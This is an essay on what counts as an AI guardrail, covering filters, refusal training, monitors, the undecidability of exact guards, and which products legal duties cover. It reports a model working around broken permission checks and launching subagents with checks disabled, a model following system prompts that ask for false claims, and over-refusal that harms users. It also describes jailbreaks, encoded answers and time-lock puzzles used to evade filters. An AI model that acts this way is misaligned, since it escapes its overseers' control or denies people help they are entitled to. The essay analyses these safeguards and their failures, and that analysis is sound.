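# What counts as an AI safety guardrail, in engineering and in law

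## What the word guardrail refers to

An AI guardrail is a measure meant to keep an artificial intelligence system from causing a particular harm. The word comes from road building, and people now apply it mostly to chatbots and other products built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce their own. Some users ask these products for malware, help with a poison, or material that a thirteen-year-old should not read. Companies therefore put checks at several points between the user and the answer, and they call some or all of them guardrails.

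People use the word "guardrail" to mean different things. A software engineer may mean a small program that scans messages, a compliance officer may mean the staff procedures as well, and a legislator who calls for guardrails on AI usually means a law. The difference hardly matters in conversation, but anyone who has to write "the provider shall maintain effective guardrails" into a statute or a contract, or decide whether a provider has complied, needs to know which measures count.

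### One request, from login to review

Suppose a security engineer asks a chatbot to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for her own company's web server, so that she can prove to her managers that the server has a weakness. A criminal could type the same request about the same server. In a large commercial product, the request passes through roughly the stages below, though smaller products skip several. The provider is the company that supplies the system, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use.

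| Stage | What it has to go on | What it can stop | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The user's identity, age and past conduct | Entry to the product, or to its riskier abilities | Provider |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) | Nothing by itself; the model reads it together with the user's words | Whatever the model will refrain from when told to | Provider or deployer |
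| Input filter | The user's message, sometimes earlier ones too | A request, before the model answers | Provider, or a deployer who adds one |
| Trained model | The whole conversation | Its own answer, by declining | The developer that trained it |
| Output filter | The answer as it appears | An answer, before the user has all of it | Provider, or a deployer who adds one |
| Tool permissions | The action the model proposes | Running code, sending an email, making a payment | Deployer, sometimes the user |
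| Logging and later review | Records across days and conversations | The next attempt | Provider |

What a model will do can depend heavily on the account using it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, reports that Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic sells one model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two states that they have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ in the safeguards around them. One weakness of relying on accounts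 is that someone who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's access.

A system prompt is easy to change. A bank might use one to tell the model to discuss only banking. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own chatbot's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. Users can tell the model to ignore the system prompt, so developers train their models to rank it above the user's words. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override that ranking in its internal tests. Whoever deploys the model controls the system prompt and can also use it to ask for bad behavior. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its recent predecessors to follow system prompts that asked for false claims, where the model judged the harm to be low.

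Filters are separate software that checks requests or outputs and can block them. The crudest is a list of forbidden words. Such a list would catch "exploit" in both the engineer's message and a schoolchild's essay on how empires exploited their colonies. Most current filters are therefore models themselves, smaller than the chatbot and trained for one job. Their makers collect messages, label each by category (violence, self-harm, malware, harmless), and train the filter until it can predict the labels of new messages. The filter returns a category or a score for each message, and somebody has to choose the score at which it blocks. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's version, which runs many small detectors side by side. Some classify text, some pick out personal data, and some compare the text with protected material. A "policy manager" then decides whether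 to mask something or warn.

Filters that reason step by step about a message are harder to fool but slow and expensive to run. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) aims to make them faster and cheaper. OpenAI uses two tiers so that it doesn't have to run such a filter on every response. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's list of threats, examines the response and blocks it if the risk is high.

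If the engineer's message gets past the input filter, the outcome depends on refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. A language model trained only on general text does not reliably decline them, so developers train it further. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot over many rounds to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse such requests. In Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating, and it criticises and revises answers using written principles.

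This training produces a tendency spread through the model's weights. No line of code forbids exploits, and nobody can inspect the model to see what it will refuse. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the difficulty as a sampling problem, because the training examples are sparse and the possible conversations are practically unlimited. People who want a forbidden answer look for gaps using wordings known as jailbreaks. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks with the filters switched off, and Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, although half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

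An output filter checks the model's answer, so it can catch harmful content that could not have been predicted from the question. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers passing through the network as the model computes. If the pattern resembles one that precedes harmful content, the system holds back the text until a separate check has judged it, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, whereas IBM designed OneShield to work with any model.

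So far the worst outcome is a piece of text, but many chatbots can also act, and with the right tools connected this one could run the exploit as well as write it. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) separates content guardrails, which "operate at the boundary between the model and the user", from control over what may execute. Under execution control, the model only proposes an action, and ordinary software checks whether this user may take it in this session. The permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching subagents (helper processes that take on part of a task) with the checks disabled. Anthropic puts such behaviour at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. OpenAI uses another monitor to check Astra's reasoning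 and actions. It can pause a task, but it runs alongside the task, and OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor pauses it.

The last type of guardrail is review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag conversations and trained staff who read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag or ban the user, who may appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Review happens too late to stop the first answer, but it is better suited to catching someone who splits an attack into ten harmless-looking questions and asks them over two weeks.

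### Misses and over-blocking

Any of these checks can fail in two ways. A miss occurs when the guardrail lets a harmful request or output through. Over-blocking occurs when it stops a request or output that the policy permits; engineers also call this a false positive, or over-refusal when the model itself declines. If a filter returns a score, lowering the score at which it blocks makes it miss fewer harmful messages but stop more harmless ones.

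SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, measured both errors on Astra with its safeguards in place, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 99%. These figures are rough because SecureBio counted as refusals some answers that a jury of models judged to be empty of substance, and it has noted that the answers that do get through vary a good deal in how dangerous they are. OpenAI's own tests of the model without filters showed a similar pattern. On biology prompts with both peaceful and harmful uses, Astra's score for safe responses rose from 0.911 to 0.970, while its score for not over-refusing benign prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

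Anthropic presents the same trade-off as its own decision. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber work than the model before it, the company chose a wider safety margin and expects its classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses. When Anthropic tested another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, on cyber requests in a coding tool, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both counts across a broader set of safety topics. Moving a threshold cannot achieve this, but better training can if it separates two kinds of message that an older model treated alike.

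Whether refusing the security engineer counts as over-blocking depends on the provider's policy, not on her intentions. Anthropic counts uses that "the classifier is not intended to block" as false positives, but it intends to block some work that is useful to both attackers and defenders, except for users in its vetted programmes. If that work includes writing exploits, refusing her request is correct under the policy. A provider with a broad enough policy could report very little over-blocking and still refuse many people like her.

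### Definitions that exclude one another

Researchers who build filters tend to use the word guardrail only for filters. *DT-Guard* (2026), which presents one such filter, treats training separately, as safety alignment, and describes guardrails as "runtime safety layers for moderating user inputs and model outputs", meaning layers that work while the product is answering people. *SEALGuard* (2025), on filtering in South-East Asian languages, also places guardrails outside the model. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski give lawyers the same definition in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*: "filters placed around an AI system to prevent certain kinds of outputs". The three work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and have an interest in concluding that filters are not enough. They are right, though, that a chatbot can discriminate against a protected group without using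 any word that a filter would catch.

Distinguishing a model's training from the filters outside it is useful in practice. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* points out that refusal training changes the model and is costly to redo after release, while a company can replace an external filter on its own schedule. A hospital that rents a chatbot from a large developer usually has no say in how the developer trained it to refuse, but it can put its own filter in front of the chatbot.

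Other researchers include training in the definition. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* surveys efforts to build "behavioral guardrails" and begins with training, as the earliest and most widely adopted kind. The Astra system card has a similar usage. SecureBio tested a version of the model without its trained biology refusals, and the card calls that version "bio-railfree", where "rail" refers to the training.

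The widest definition here is in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), written for regulated fields such as clinical research. It defines guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries that constrain AI behavior", which seems to cover almost any precaution. Such guardrails include removing harmful data before training, access control, and human review of what the system has flagged.

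These definitions disagree about which products have guardrails. If a provider's model refuses harmful requests very well but the provider runs no filter, it has no guardrails by the *DT-Guard* definition and the most common kind by the *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails* definition. A provider that adds a filter to a model that never learned to refuse fully meets the *DT-Guard* definition. Under Kandikatla and Radeljić's definition, a company with neither a filter nor a model that refuses could still have guardrails if a staff member approves each output.

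Even the narrow usage has unclear boundaries. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions runtime controls check, treats guardrails as tools that screen inputs and outputs, but includes several that check what an agent does. *Bounded Autonomy* puts control of actions in a different layer. DeLuca and colleagues compare guardrail suites to a live firewall, yet their list of notable guardrail solutions includes Constitutional AI, a training method. They also call vulnerability scanners, which attack a model to test it and block nothing, "another important category of guardrails". Activation classifiers are hard to place inside or outside the narrow usage because they are separate software but work by reading the model's internal state.

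In politics, "guardrail" often means the regulation itself. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer science researcher Colton Crum use the word this way when they argue for a more flexible kind of regulation. In this sense, a country without AI regulation has no guardrails, even if companies there use safety filters.

Formal documents tend to use words other than "guardrail". The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "safeguards" for measures taken during training, at deployment and in monitoring after release. Anthropic describes its compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in terms of risk assessment and "mitigation". In Kandikatla and Radeljić's summary, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems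 include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The EU prohibition on sexual deepfake systems, which applies from 2 December 2026, depends on whether safeguards are adequate.

A drafter who writes "safeguards" instead of "guardrails" still has to say whether the term includes trained refusals. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" than its twin and in another as having "no safeguards". The second phrase presumably refers only to the added filters, because the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

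### The objection to the road metaphor

A programmer's opinion piece in Fair Observer rejects the comparison between road guardrails and checks on a language model. A road guardrail does nothing to a car until the car hits it, and then it stops the car. The author argues that checks on a language model make a disaster less likely without preventing it, and that they dilute the answers given to people whose requests were nowhere near dangerous. The author concludes that either the guardrails or the AI will not work.

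The description is accurate for refusal training and filters. SecureBio's figures for Astra show that some harmful requests got through and some benign ones were stopped in the same test. But the conclusion goes too far, because a system that refuses 83% of the requests it should and allows 95% of the rest is neither useless nor broken. Whether it is good enough depends on the harm in question. Some of the stages also behave much like a steel rail. If the software that carries out the model's actions has no credentials for the payment system, the model cannot make a payment through it, no matter how the user words the request, and a user who only wants to know the opening hours won't notice the restriction.

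A defender of the word could add that the objection overstates how reliable road barriers are. Highway engineers crash-test a barrier with a vehicle of a given weight, at a given speed and angle, and a heavier lorry may go through it. The barrier therefore comes with a rating, and people can ask for a similar rating for an AI filter, showing which attacks it withstood and how many.

Safety researchers also compare these measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a diagram in the International AI Safety Report in which each slice is a layer of defence, with holes that the other layers may cover. This works only if the holes are in different places. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that a wording that gets past the model is less likely to get past the classifiers too.

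## Stating what a guardrail must prevent

No one can test a guardrail until its requirement specifies the harm it must prevent. Drafters usually use a legal category, such as fraud, defamation, incitement or practising law without a licence. Courts apply these categories after the event, with witnesses, documents and months to consider one case, whereas a filter has only a piece of text or an image and about a second to classify it.

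Much of what a court would consider does not appear in the content a filter checks. Fraud depends on intent, and a bank's training department could ask for the same letter about a frozen account as a swindler. Defamation depends on truth, so whether "the councillor took the money" is libel may depend on what the councillor did. Incitement depends on what the audience is likely to do next, and the lawfulness of an intimate image often depends on whether the person shown consented. Someone therefore has to replace the legal category with a description of visible features that people can use to sort examples. Developers train the filter on those sorted examples, and testers later use them to count its mistakes.

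### From a legal rule to labelling instructions

Take the rule "the system shall not give unlicensed legal advice". The word "unlicensed" separates a lawyer from an impostor when the adviser is a person. A chatbot never holds a licence, so the word either condemns every answer or adds nothing, and the drafter has to drop it and define "legal advice" instead. There is no single definition to copy. In the United States, each state draws its own line around the practice of law. Lawyers do commonly distinguish legal information, which is what the law says in general, from legal advice, which is what it means for a particular person and what that person should do. Instructions for people labelling users' requests could build on that distinction (this set is an invented illustration):

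1. Label a request "block" if a full answer would apply the law to a real person's situation and either recommend what to do or predict the outcome.
2. Label it "allow" if a full answer would only state what the law says, explain a term or a procedure, or point to a form or a lawyer.
3. Label invented cases, such as fiction and exam questions, "allow".
4. Ignore any claim by the user to be a lawyer, because you cannot check it.

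Most requests are easy to sort this way. "What is a non-compete clause?" is information, and "Should I plead guilty on Thursday?" calls for advice. These three are harder:

- "My landlord has had my deposit for 35 days. How long does a landlord in my state have to return one?"
- "Here is the court's form for answering an eviction claim. I've put in the facts. Can you write the defence section so it sounds right?"
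- "In my novel, a nurse has signed a non-compete and has to say yes or no to a job across the street in eleven days. Would she get away with it?"

Labellers who have read the instructions carefully can still disagree about these requests. On the deposit, one labeller would allow the request because the user asks only for a number that is in the statute. Another would block it because the user could compare that number with the 35 days to learn whether the landlord has broken the law. On the form, the first labeller sees help with writing, while the second notices that whoever writes the defence section has to choose a defence. Rule 3 allows the nurse request because the nurse is fictional, but eleven days is an oddly exact deadline for a novel, and a labeller might reasonably suspect that the user is the nurse.

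The drafter can settle each dispute with another rule, for example "if the user mentions their own facts, block, even if the question is general". Labellers will then agree more often, but the instructions will move further from the law. They already differ from it in both directions. Rule 4 blocks a paralegal who asks about a client's case under a lawyer's supervision, which is ordinary lawful work. Rule 2 allows a confident statement of an outdated filing deadline, which could hurt a tenant more than sound but forbidden advice would.

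### Building a benchmark from written policies

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this kind of translation on a large scale in *POLY-GUARD*, using language models for most of the drafting. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, education and social media, extracted over 1,000 rules from them, and generated more than 100,000 examples. They then tested 19 guards, which are ready-made filters from companies and research groups.

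The legal rules came from seven documents on AI in legal work, published by the American Bar Association, the bars of California, Florida, Texas and the District of Columbia, the National Center for State Courts, and the judiciary of England and Wales. A model processed each document two pages at a time and rewrote what it found as rules beginning "LLMs should not". This produced 200 rules in 75 risk categories. For each rule, a model then wrote five requests that would break it and five that would not, 2,000 in total.

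Kang and colleagues instructed the extracting model to keep only malicious uses and to skip routine professional duties, such as competence, honest billing and care with client data. Bar guidance on AI is largely about those duties, so much of it was left out, although the categories still include "billing improprieties" and "unverified citations". A good score on the law requests therefore shows mainly that a guard detects attempts to forge evidence or file fraudulent papers, not necessarily that it would detect legal advice to a tenant.

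The benchmark also judges intent using information that no deployed filter has. After writing the rule-breaking requests, the researchers had a model reword them to seem well-intentioned while still asking for the same thing. The reworded requests are still labelled "unsafe" because the researchers know which rule each one came from. The guard gets only the reworded text, and a human labeller given the same text might well have labelled some of these requests "safe".

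The guards' results on the law requests differed widely. Recall is the share of rule-breaking requests that a guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that break a rule. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. The last column is calculated from the other two, which is possible because half of the requests are harmless.

| Guard | Recall on law requests | F1 | Harmless requests flagged (calculated) |
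|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 86.6% | 62.2 | about 92% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 74.3% | 80.2 | about 11% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 65.8% | 56.6 | about 67% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 63.8% | 76.4 | about 3% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 33.1% | 46.0 | about 11% |

Google's ShieldGemma 2B and OpenAI's text moderation service caught none of the rule-breaking requests. LlamaGuard 2 had the highest recall of the 19 guards, but its F1 score was lower than the 66.7 that a program flagging everything would have reached. If a contract had required only high recall, the best choice would have been LlamaGuard 2, which stops nearly everyone.

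Recall also depends on the category. In finance, where Kang and colleagues built the data in the same way, WildGuard caught 37% of the rule-breaking requests in one category drawn from a US Treasury report and 100% in two others. These extremes are less reliable, because a category with a single rule has only five such requests. The difference between categories in Instagram's rules is more reliable because it averages over all the guards. Average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A post usually shows hateful language but not whether the account holder is who he claims to be, which may explain part of the gap, although the researchers did not test this.

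### Filters that read the policy

A guard may do badly on legal misconduct simply because nobody trained it on that. *SafePyramid* (2026), a newer benchmark, points out that most guard models learn one fixed list of risk categories, so a company with a different rule has to retrain the guard or accept the mismatch. Newer guards take the written policy as an input along with the message, so a drafter could in principle paste in the four instructions above and change them later. *SafePyramid* tests whether such a guard can name which rules a conversation has broken. This is more useful to an inspector than a bare "unsafe" because the named rules can be checked against the policy.

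A guard that accepts a policy may still not follow it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking messages that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and running the guard again. The correct verdict was now "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically to apply custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. In the other cases, it apparently kept blocking because of what it had learned about harmful messages in training. A regulator who amended a rule therefore could not assume that the filter's behaviour had changed just because the provider had updated the policy file.

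*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. A photograph of a man drinking beer might be acceptable on a restaurant's site but not in a children's app. The benchmark pairs one image with two policies that require opposite answers, and a guard gets credit only if both its answers are right. A guard that ignores the policy and always answers "unsafe" gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs.

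The alternative is to train a separate filter for each policy, which requires labelled examples. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) reports that models working from a written prompt are inconsistent on the borderline cases of a custom policy. To avoid paying people to label thousands of messages, its system generates examples from a short description of the task and has several models debate whether each label is right. In the paper's experiments, small filters trained on these examples outperformed large commercial models. Greater consistency is a gain, but if the models debate the request from the nurse's novelist and label it "allow", that label fills a gap the drafter left in the policy, and nobody with legal authority has reviewed it.

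### When an exact guard can exist

Better drafting or training might reduce all of these failures. But suppose the drafting is perfect, so that every possible output is either forbidden or permitted and nobody disputes which. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when it is then possible to build a guard that makes no mistakes.

They define a generator as a program, such as a language model, that takes a prompt and some random choices and produces a finite string of symbols as its output. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that receives the prompt and the output and returns "block" or "pass". A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it does both. Soundness or permissiveness is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound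 and a guard that passes everything is permissive.

Their main theorem concerns generators that can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices. For such a generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program, given any string, finishes and correctly reports whether the policy forbids it.

One half of the proof is immediate. If such a program exists, the engineer can use it as the guard.

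For the other half, suppose you have an exact guard and want to know whether the policy forbids a certain string. The guard also needs a prompt, and its verdict is reliable only for outputs that the prompt could have produced. So you run the generator on each combination of prompt and random choices, in order, until it produces your string, which it eventually must because this generator can produce every string. You then give the guard that prompt and the string, and its verdict is correct. This method works for any string, so it is a decision program for the policy. If no decision program can exist, no exact guard can exist either.

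Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, say a thousand, an engineer could attach a list of corrections and have an exact guard, which is impossible. A guard that makes only one kind of error, either missing or over-blocking, must make infinitely many errors of that kind.

### Banned phrases and running programs

A list of banned phrases is decidable because a simple program can read the output from left to right, check for each phrase, and finish when the text ends. The program can also use some context, for instance by forbidding a word unless a certain second word comes right after it. A guard can therefore enforce the list exactly with little compute, but the list may describe the harm poorly, as the schoolchild's essay on exploited colonies showed.

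No guardrail can correctly judge every program against the rule "do not output a program that deletes the user's files when run". This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first without letting it touch any files, then deletes the user's files if the first ever stops. The second program deletes files exactly when the first one stops, so a guardrail that always judged the second correctly would also determine whether the first stops.

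The argument extends beyond files. Amer and colleagues adapt Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, to show that the same holds for every policy that judges programs purely by the actions they perform, as long as it forbids some programs and permits others. They also find that testing can confirm that a program is harmful, by running it until the harm occurs, but no general method can confirm every harmless program as harmless, however long it runs.

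Small changes in wording can make a rule decidable again. "Deletes a file within its first million steps on this input" is decidable, because a tester can run the program in isolation for a million steps and check whether it deletes a file. If every program the system produces is certain to stop within a number of steps that a tester can calculate from its text, the original rule becomes decidable for those programs too.

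The other gaps between law and text fit this account less well. For truth, Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can correctly sort every true statement of arithmetic from every false one. That proof doesn't cover statements about councillors, and it isn't needed to show that a filter can't tell whether a councillor took a bribe. For later effect, they prove undecidability for messages sent to an imaginary recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they note that this "is not a theorem about persuasion".

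A policy in this sense is a fixed set of strings, so it can't account for intent or consent, and it forbids a given paragraph to everyone or to no one. The law may treat the same paragraph as improper advice to a tenant and as routine drafting for a lawyer's assistant. It would be a mistake to call that legal rule undecidable, because it isn't a policy until someone specifies which strings belong in the set. Labelling instructions are an attempt to do this, but they give the same answer for people whom the law would treat differently.

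### Watching what a program does

No guard can tell from the text of every program whether it will ever delete a file, but a program can also be checked while it runs. A monitor, as Amer and colleagues use the term, watches a running program's actions and can stop it before the next one. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences of actions is decidable. A policy that is a list of forbidden actions easily meets this condition. A monitor that stops the program whenever its next action is on the list prevents every forbidden action and never interrupts a program that wasn't about to take one. To prevent file deletions, for example, it only needs to check whether the next command is a deletion.

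The result holds only if someone has specified the harmful actions one by one, and the monitor observes every action and can stop any of them in time. The execution controls described earlier can meet these conditions. OpenAI's monitor for Astra does not, because it may pause a task too late.

Monitoring does not help when the harm lies in what a message says. Sending an email is one action, so a monitor can easily block all emails or allow them all. To block only the emails that contain a program that would delete the recipient's files, it has to judge the text before sending it, which is the same undecidable problem as with a guard. Amer and colleagues conclude that it is better to control an agent's actions at the edge of the system than to judge in advance the text that requests them. A drafter can write "The system shall not make a payment that the user has not approved" as a rule for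 a monitor, provided that approval means a recorded click, but can't do the same with "The system shall not assist fraud."

### What the theorem leaves open

Amer and colleagues take care to keep readers from mistaking the theorem for a proof that guardrails don't work. Their report is a first-version preprint, and they acknowledge that several of its results are close to known ones. The central proof is short enough for a patient reader to check.

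The theorem assumes a generator that can produce every string, but real chatbots stop at some maximum length. They therefore have a finite number of possible outputs, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists, and with it an exact guard, at least mathematically. For an undecidable policy, however, no general method can produce the table from the length limit, and the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could build or afford the guard for a particular system. The assumption is somewhat stronger than necessary, since the negative result also holds for any generator that can produce all of the programs used in the proof. But those programs have no maximum length either.

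The theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use, because infinitely many mistakes can all fall on strings that nobody ever asks for. For any pattern of use, there is a possible guard that stores correct verdicts for a huge but finite list of the most likely outputs, passes the permitted ones, and blocks everything not on the list. It never passes a forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. The possibility of such a guard is enough to show that the theorem sets no minimum, even though nobody has a general method for building one and no such method can exist for an undecidable policy.

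Attackers look for strings that the guard misjudges, so their inputs do not follow the pattern of ordinary use. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use: the share of uses that come from attackers, times an attacker's chance of success, times the loss from each success. With invented figures, if one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, however well the guard handles everyone else's inputs.

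They also object to treating over-blocking as the safe kind of mistake. A tenant with five days left to answer an eviction claim asks the deposit service what happens if she does nothing, and the cautiously tuned filter tells her to consult a lawyer. The provider's safety report would count that answer as a success, but she may lose her home because of it if she can't find a lawyer in time.

### Encoded answers and the cost of checking

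The limit on output length looks like an escape from the theorem, but two other papers give reasons not to rely on it.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied Rice's theorem to filters on language models in *LLM Censorship*. They noted that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they added an argument that works for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow instructions to encode its answer, and that the user may know how to reverse a code that the filter does not know. Any innocent-looking output might then be a forbidden one, encoded. A filter that has to catch forbidden content in every code must therefore treat all outputs alike and block either everything or nothing.

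This is consistent with the finite table of verdicts, because the table belongs to a policy that forbids particular strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues consider a policy that forbids whatever the recipient can turn into something harmful. The second policy is closer to what a legislator has in mind. Their analysis also considers the worst case over every conceivable encoding. They acknowledge that a model may make errors when it applies an encoding, although tools that run code reduce those errors.

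Glukhov and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. The first is to control access and monitor users, as is standard in computer security, where practitioners accept that some problems have no complete solution. The second is to restrict the system to a set of approved outputs. For example, a court's help desk could use a chatbot that answers legal questions by choosing among 300 answers written by the court's lawyers. Its filter would be exact, but a tenant whose unusual lease wasn't covered by those answers would get no help. Even approved outputs may not be enough, since Glukhov and colleagues also show that a user can sometimes combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one.

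In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no prompt filter works if it runs significantly faster than the model. Filters are normally much smaller and faster than the models they protect, since otherwise filtering would roughly double the computation needed for each answer. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but can't be solved without a certain amount of computing time. A large model can spend that time and recover a harmful instruction hidden in the puzzle, but the faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A related result covers filters on outputs, including filters that run longer than the model.

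These proofs show that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have led to real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than $60 million. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't indicate how often a commercial filter fails, and a purchaser who wants to know the failure rate must still measure it.

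They conclude more broadly that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety if it cannot examine the model's weights and architecture. In their words, an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". If they are right, a requirement that also credits refusal training or classifiers that read the model's internal state is better than one that only an external filter can meet. But the proofs only rule out a guarantee, and an external filter may still stop most of the harmful prompts people actually send. The proofs also expose a weakness in OpenAI's two-tier filtering, because a prompt that gets past the fast classifier never reaches the slower one.

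### Writing the requirement

In the general setting that Amer and colleagues study, no inspection of outputs can exactly enforce a rule that a system must never produce a certain output, if that output is defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend that the drafter instead specify a tolerated error rate, the use and the adversary for which it holds, and who reviews the cases that the system gets wrong. The mathematics shows that errors will exist, and policy writers have to choose which ones to accept.

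For the tenants' service, "the system shall not give unlicensed legal advice" might be replaced by requirements like these. Two people label a random sample of the service's own requests under the attached instructions. A named lawyer decides the cases on which they differ and publishes the decisions as amendments to the instructions. The system may answer no more than an agreed share of the requests marked "block" and refuse no more than an agreed share of those marked "allow". When testers with an ordinary account, a week's time and no inside knowledge submit requests they know are forbidden, the system may answer no more than a second agreed share. Payments and court filings are not subject to these rates, because software that the model cannot override blocks them until the tenant clicks to approve.

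## Deciding which system and which company the duty covers

The error rates proposed for the tenants' service apply to "the system", so a drafter has to define that term. Naming the model is not enough, because a company can sell one model with different protections to different customers, and other companies can build on it, download it or connect it to their own machines. A regulator may test a version that has guardrails when the version someone used to do harm had none.

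### One model sold with different protections

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.1 pair, they are one model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

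The switch to Opus 4.8 complicates testing because a tester who sends Fable 5 a forbidden request may get an answer that Fable 5 did not write. If Opus 4.8 gives harmful help, a requirement should count that as a failure of the product, since the customer received the help from a product called Fable 5.

OpenAI varies protection by account, which is why GPT-6 Astra completed so many more exploit tasks with Daybreak Blue than with ordinary access. At launch, OpenAI opened Astra's most advanced cyber work only to selected testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue later. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, and one approval covers an organisation's use of OpenAI's programming interface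 (API), ChatGPT and Codex.

Vetted users can also get a different model. Partners in the Daybreak Red tier have access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse certain risky tasks less often, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

| Product | Who can use it | How the protection differs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General public | Classifiers on; Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests |
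| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted Glasswing partners | Same model, some safeguards removed |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary account | Customers without special approval | Default refusals and filters |
| GPT-6 Astra, higher-risk account | Users whom OpenAI rates as higher risk | More refusals, and monitoring that takes in more context |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Permits much more exploit work |
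| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red partners | Separate model, built to refuse less |

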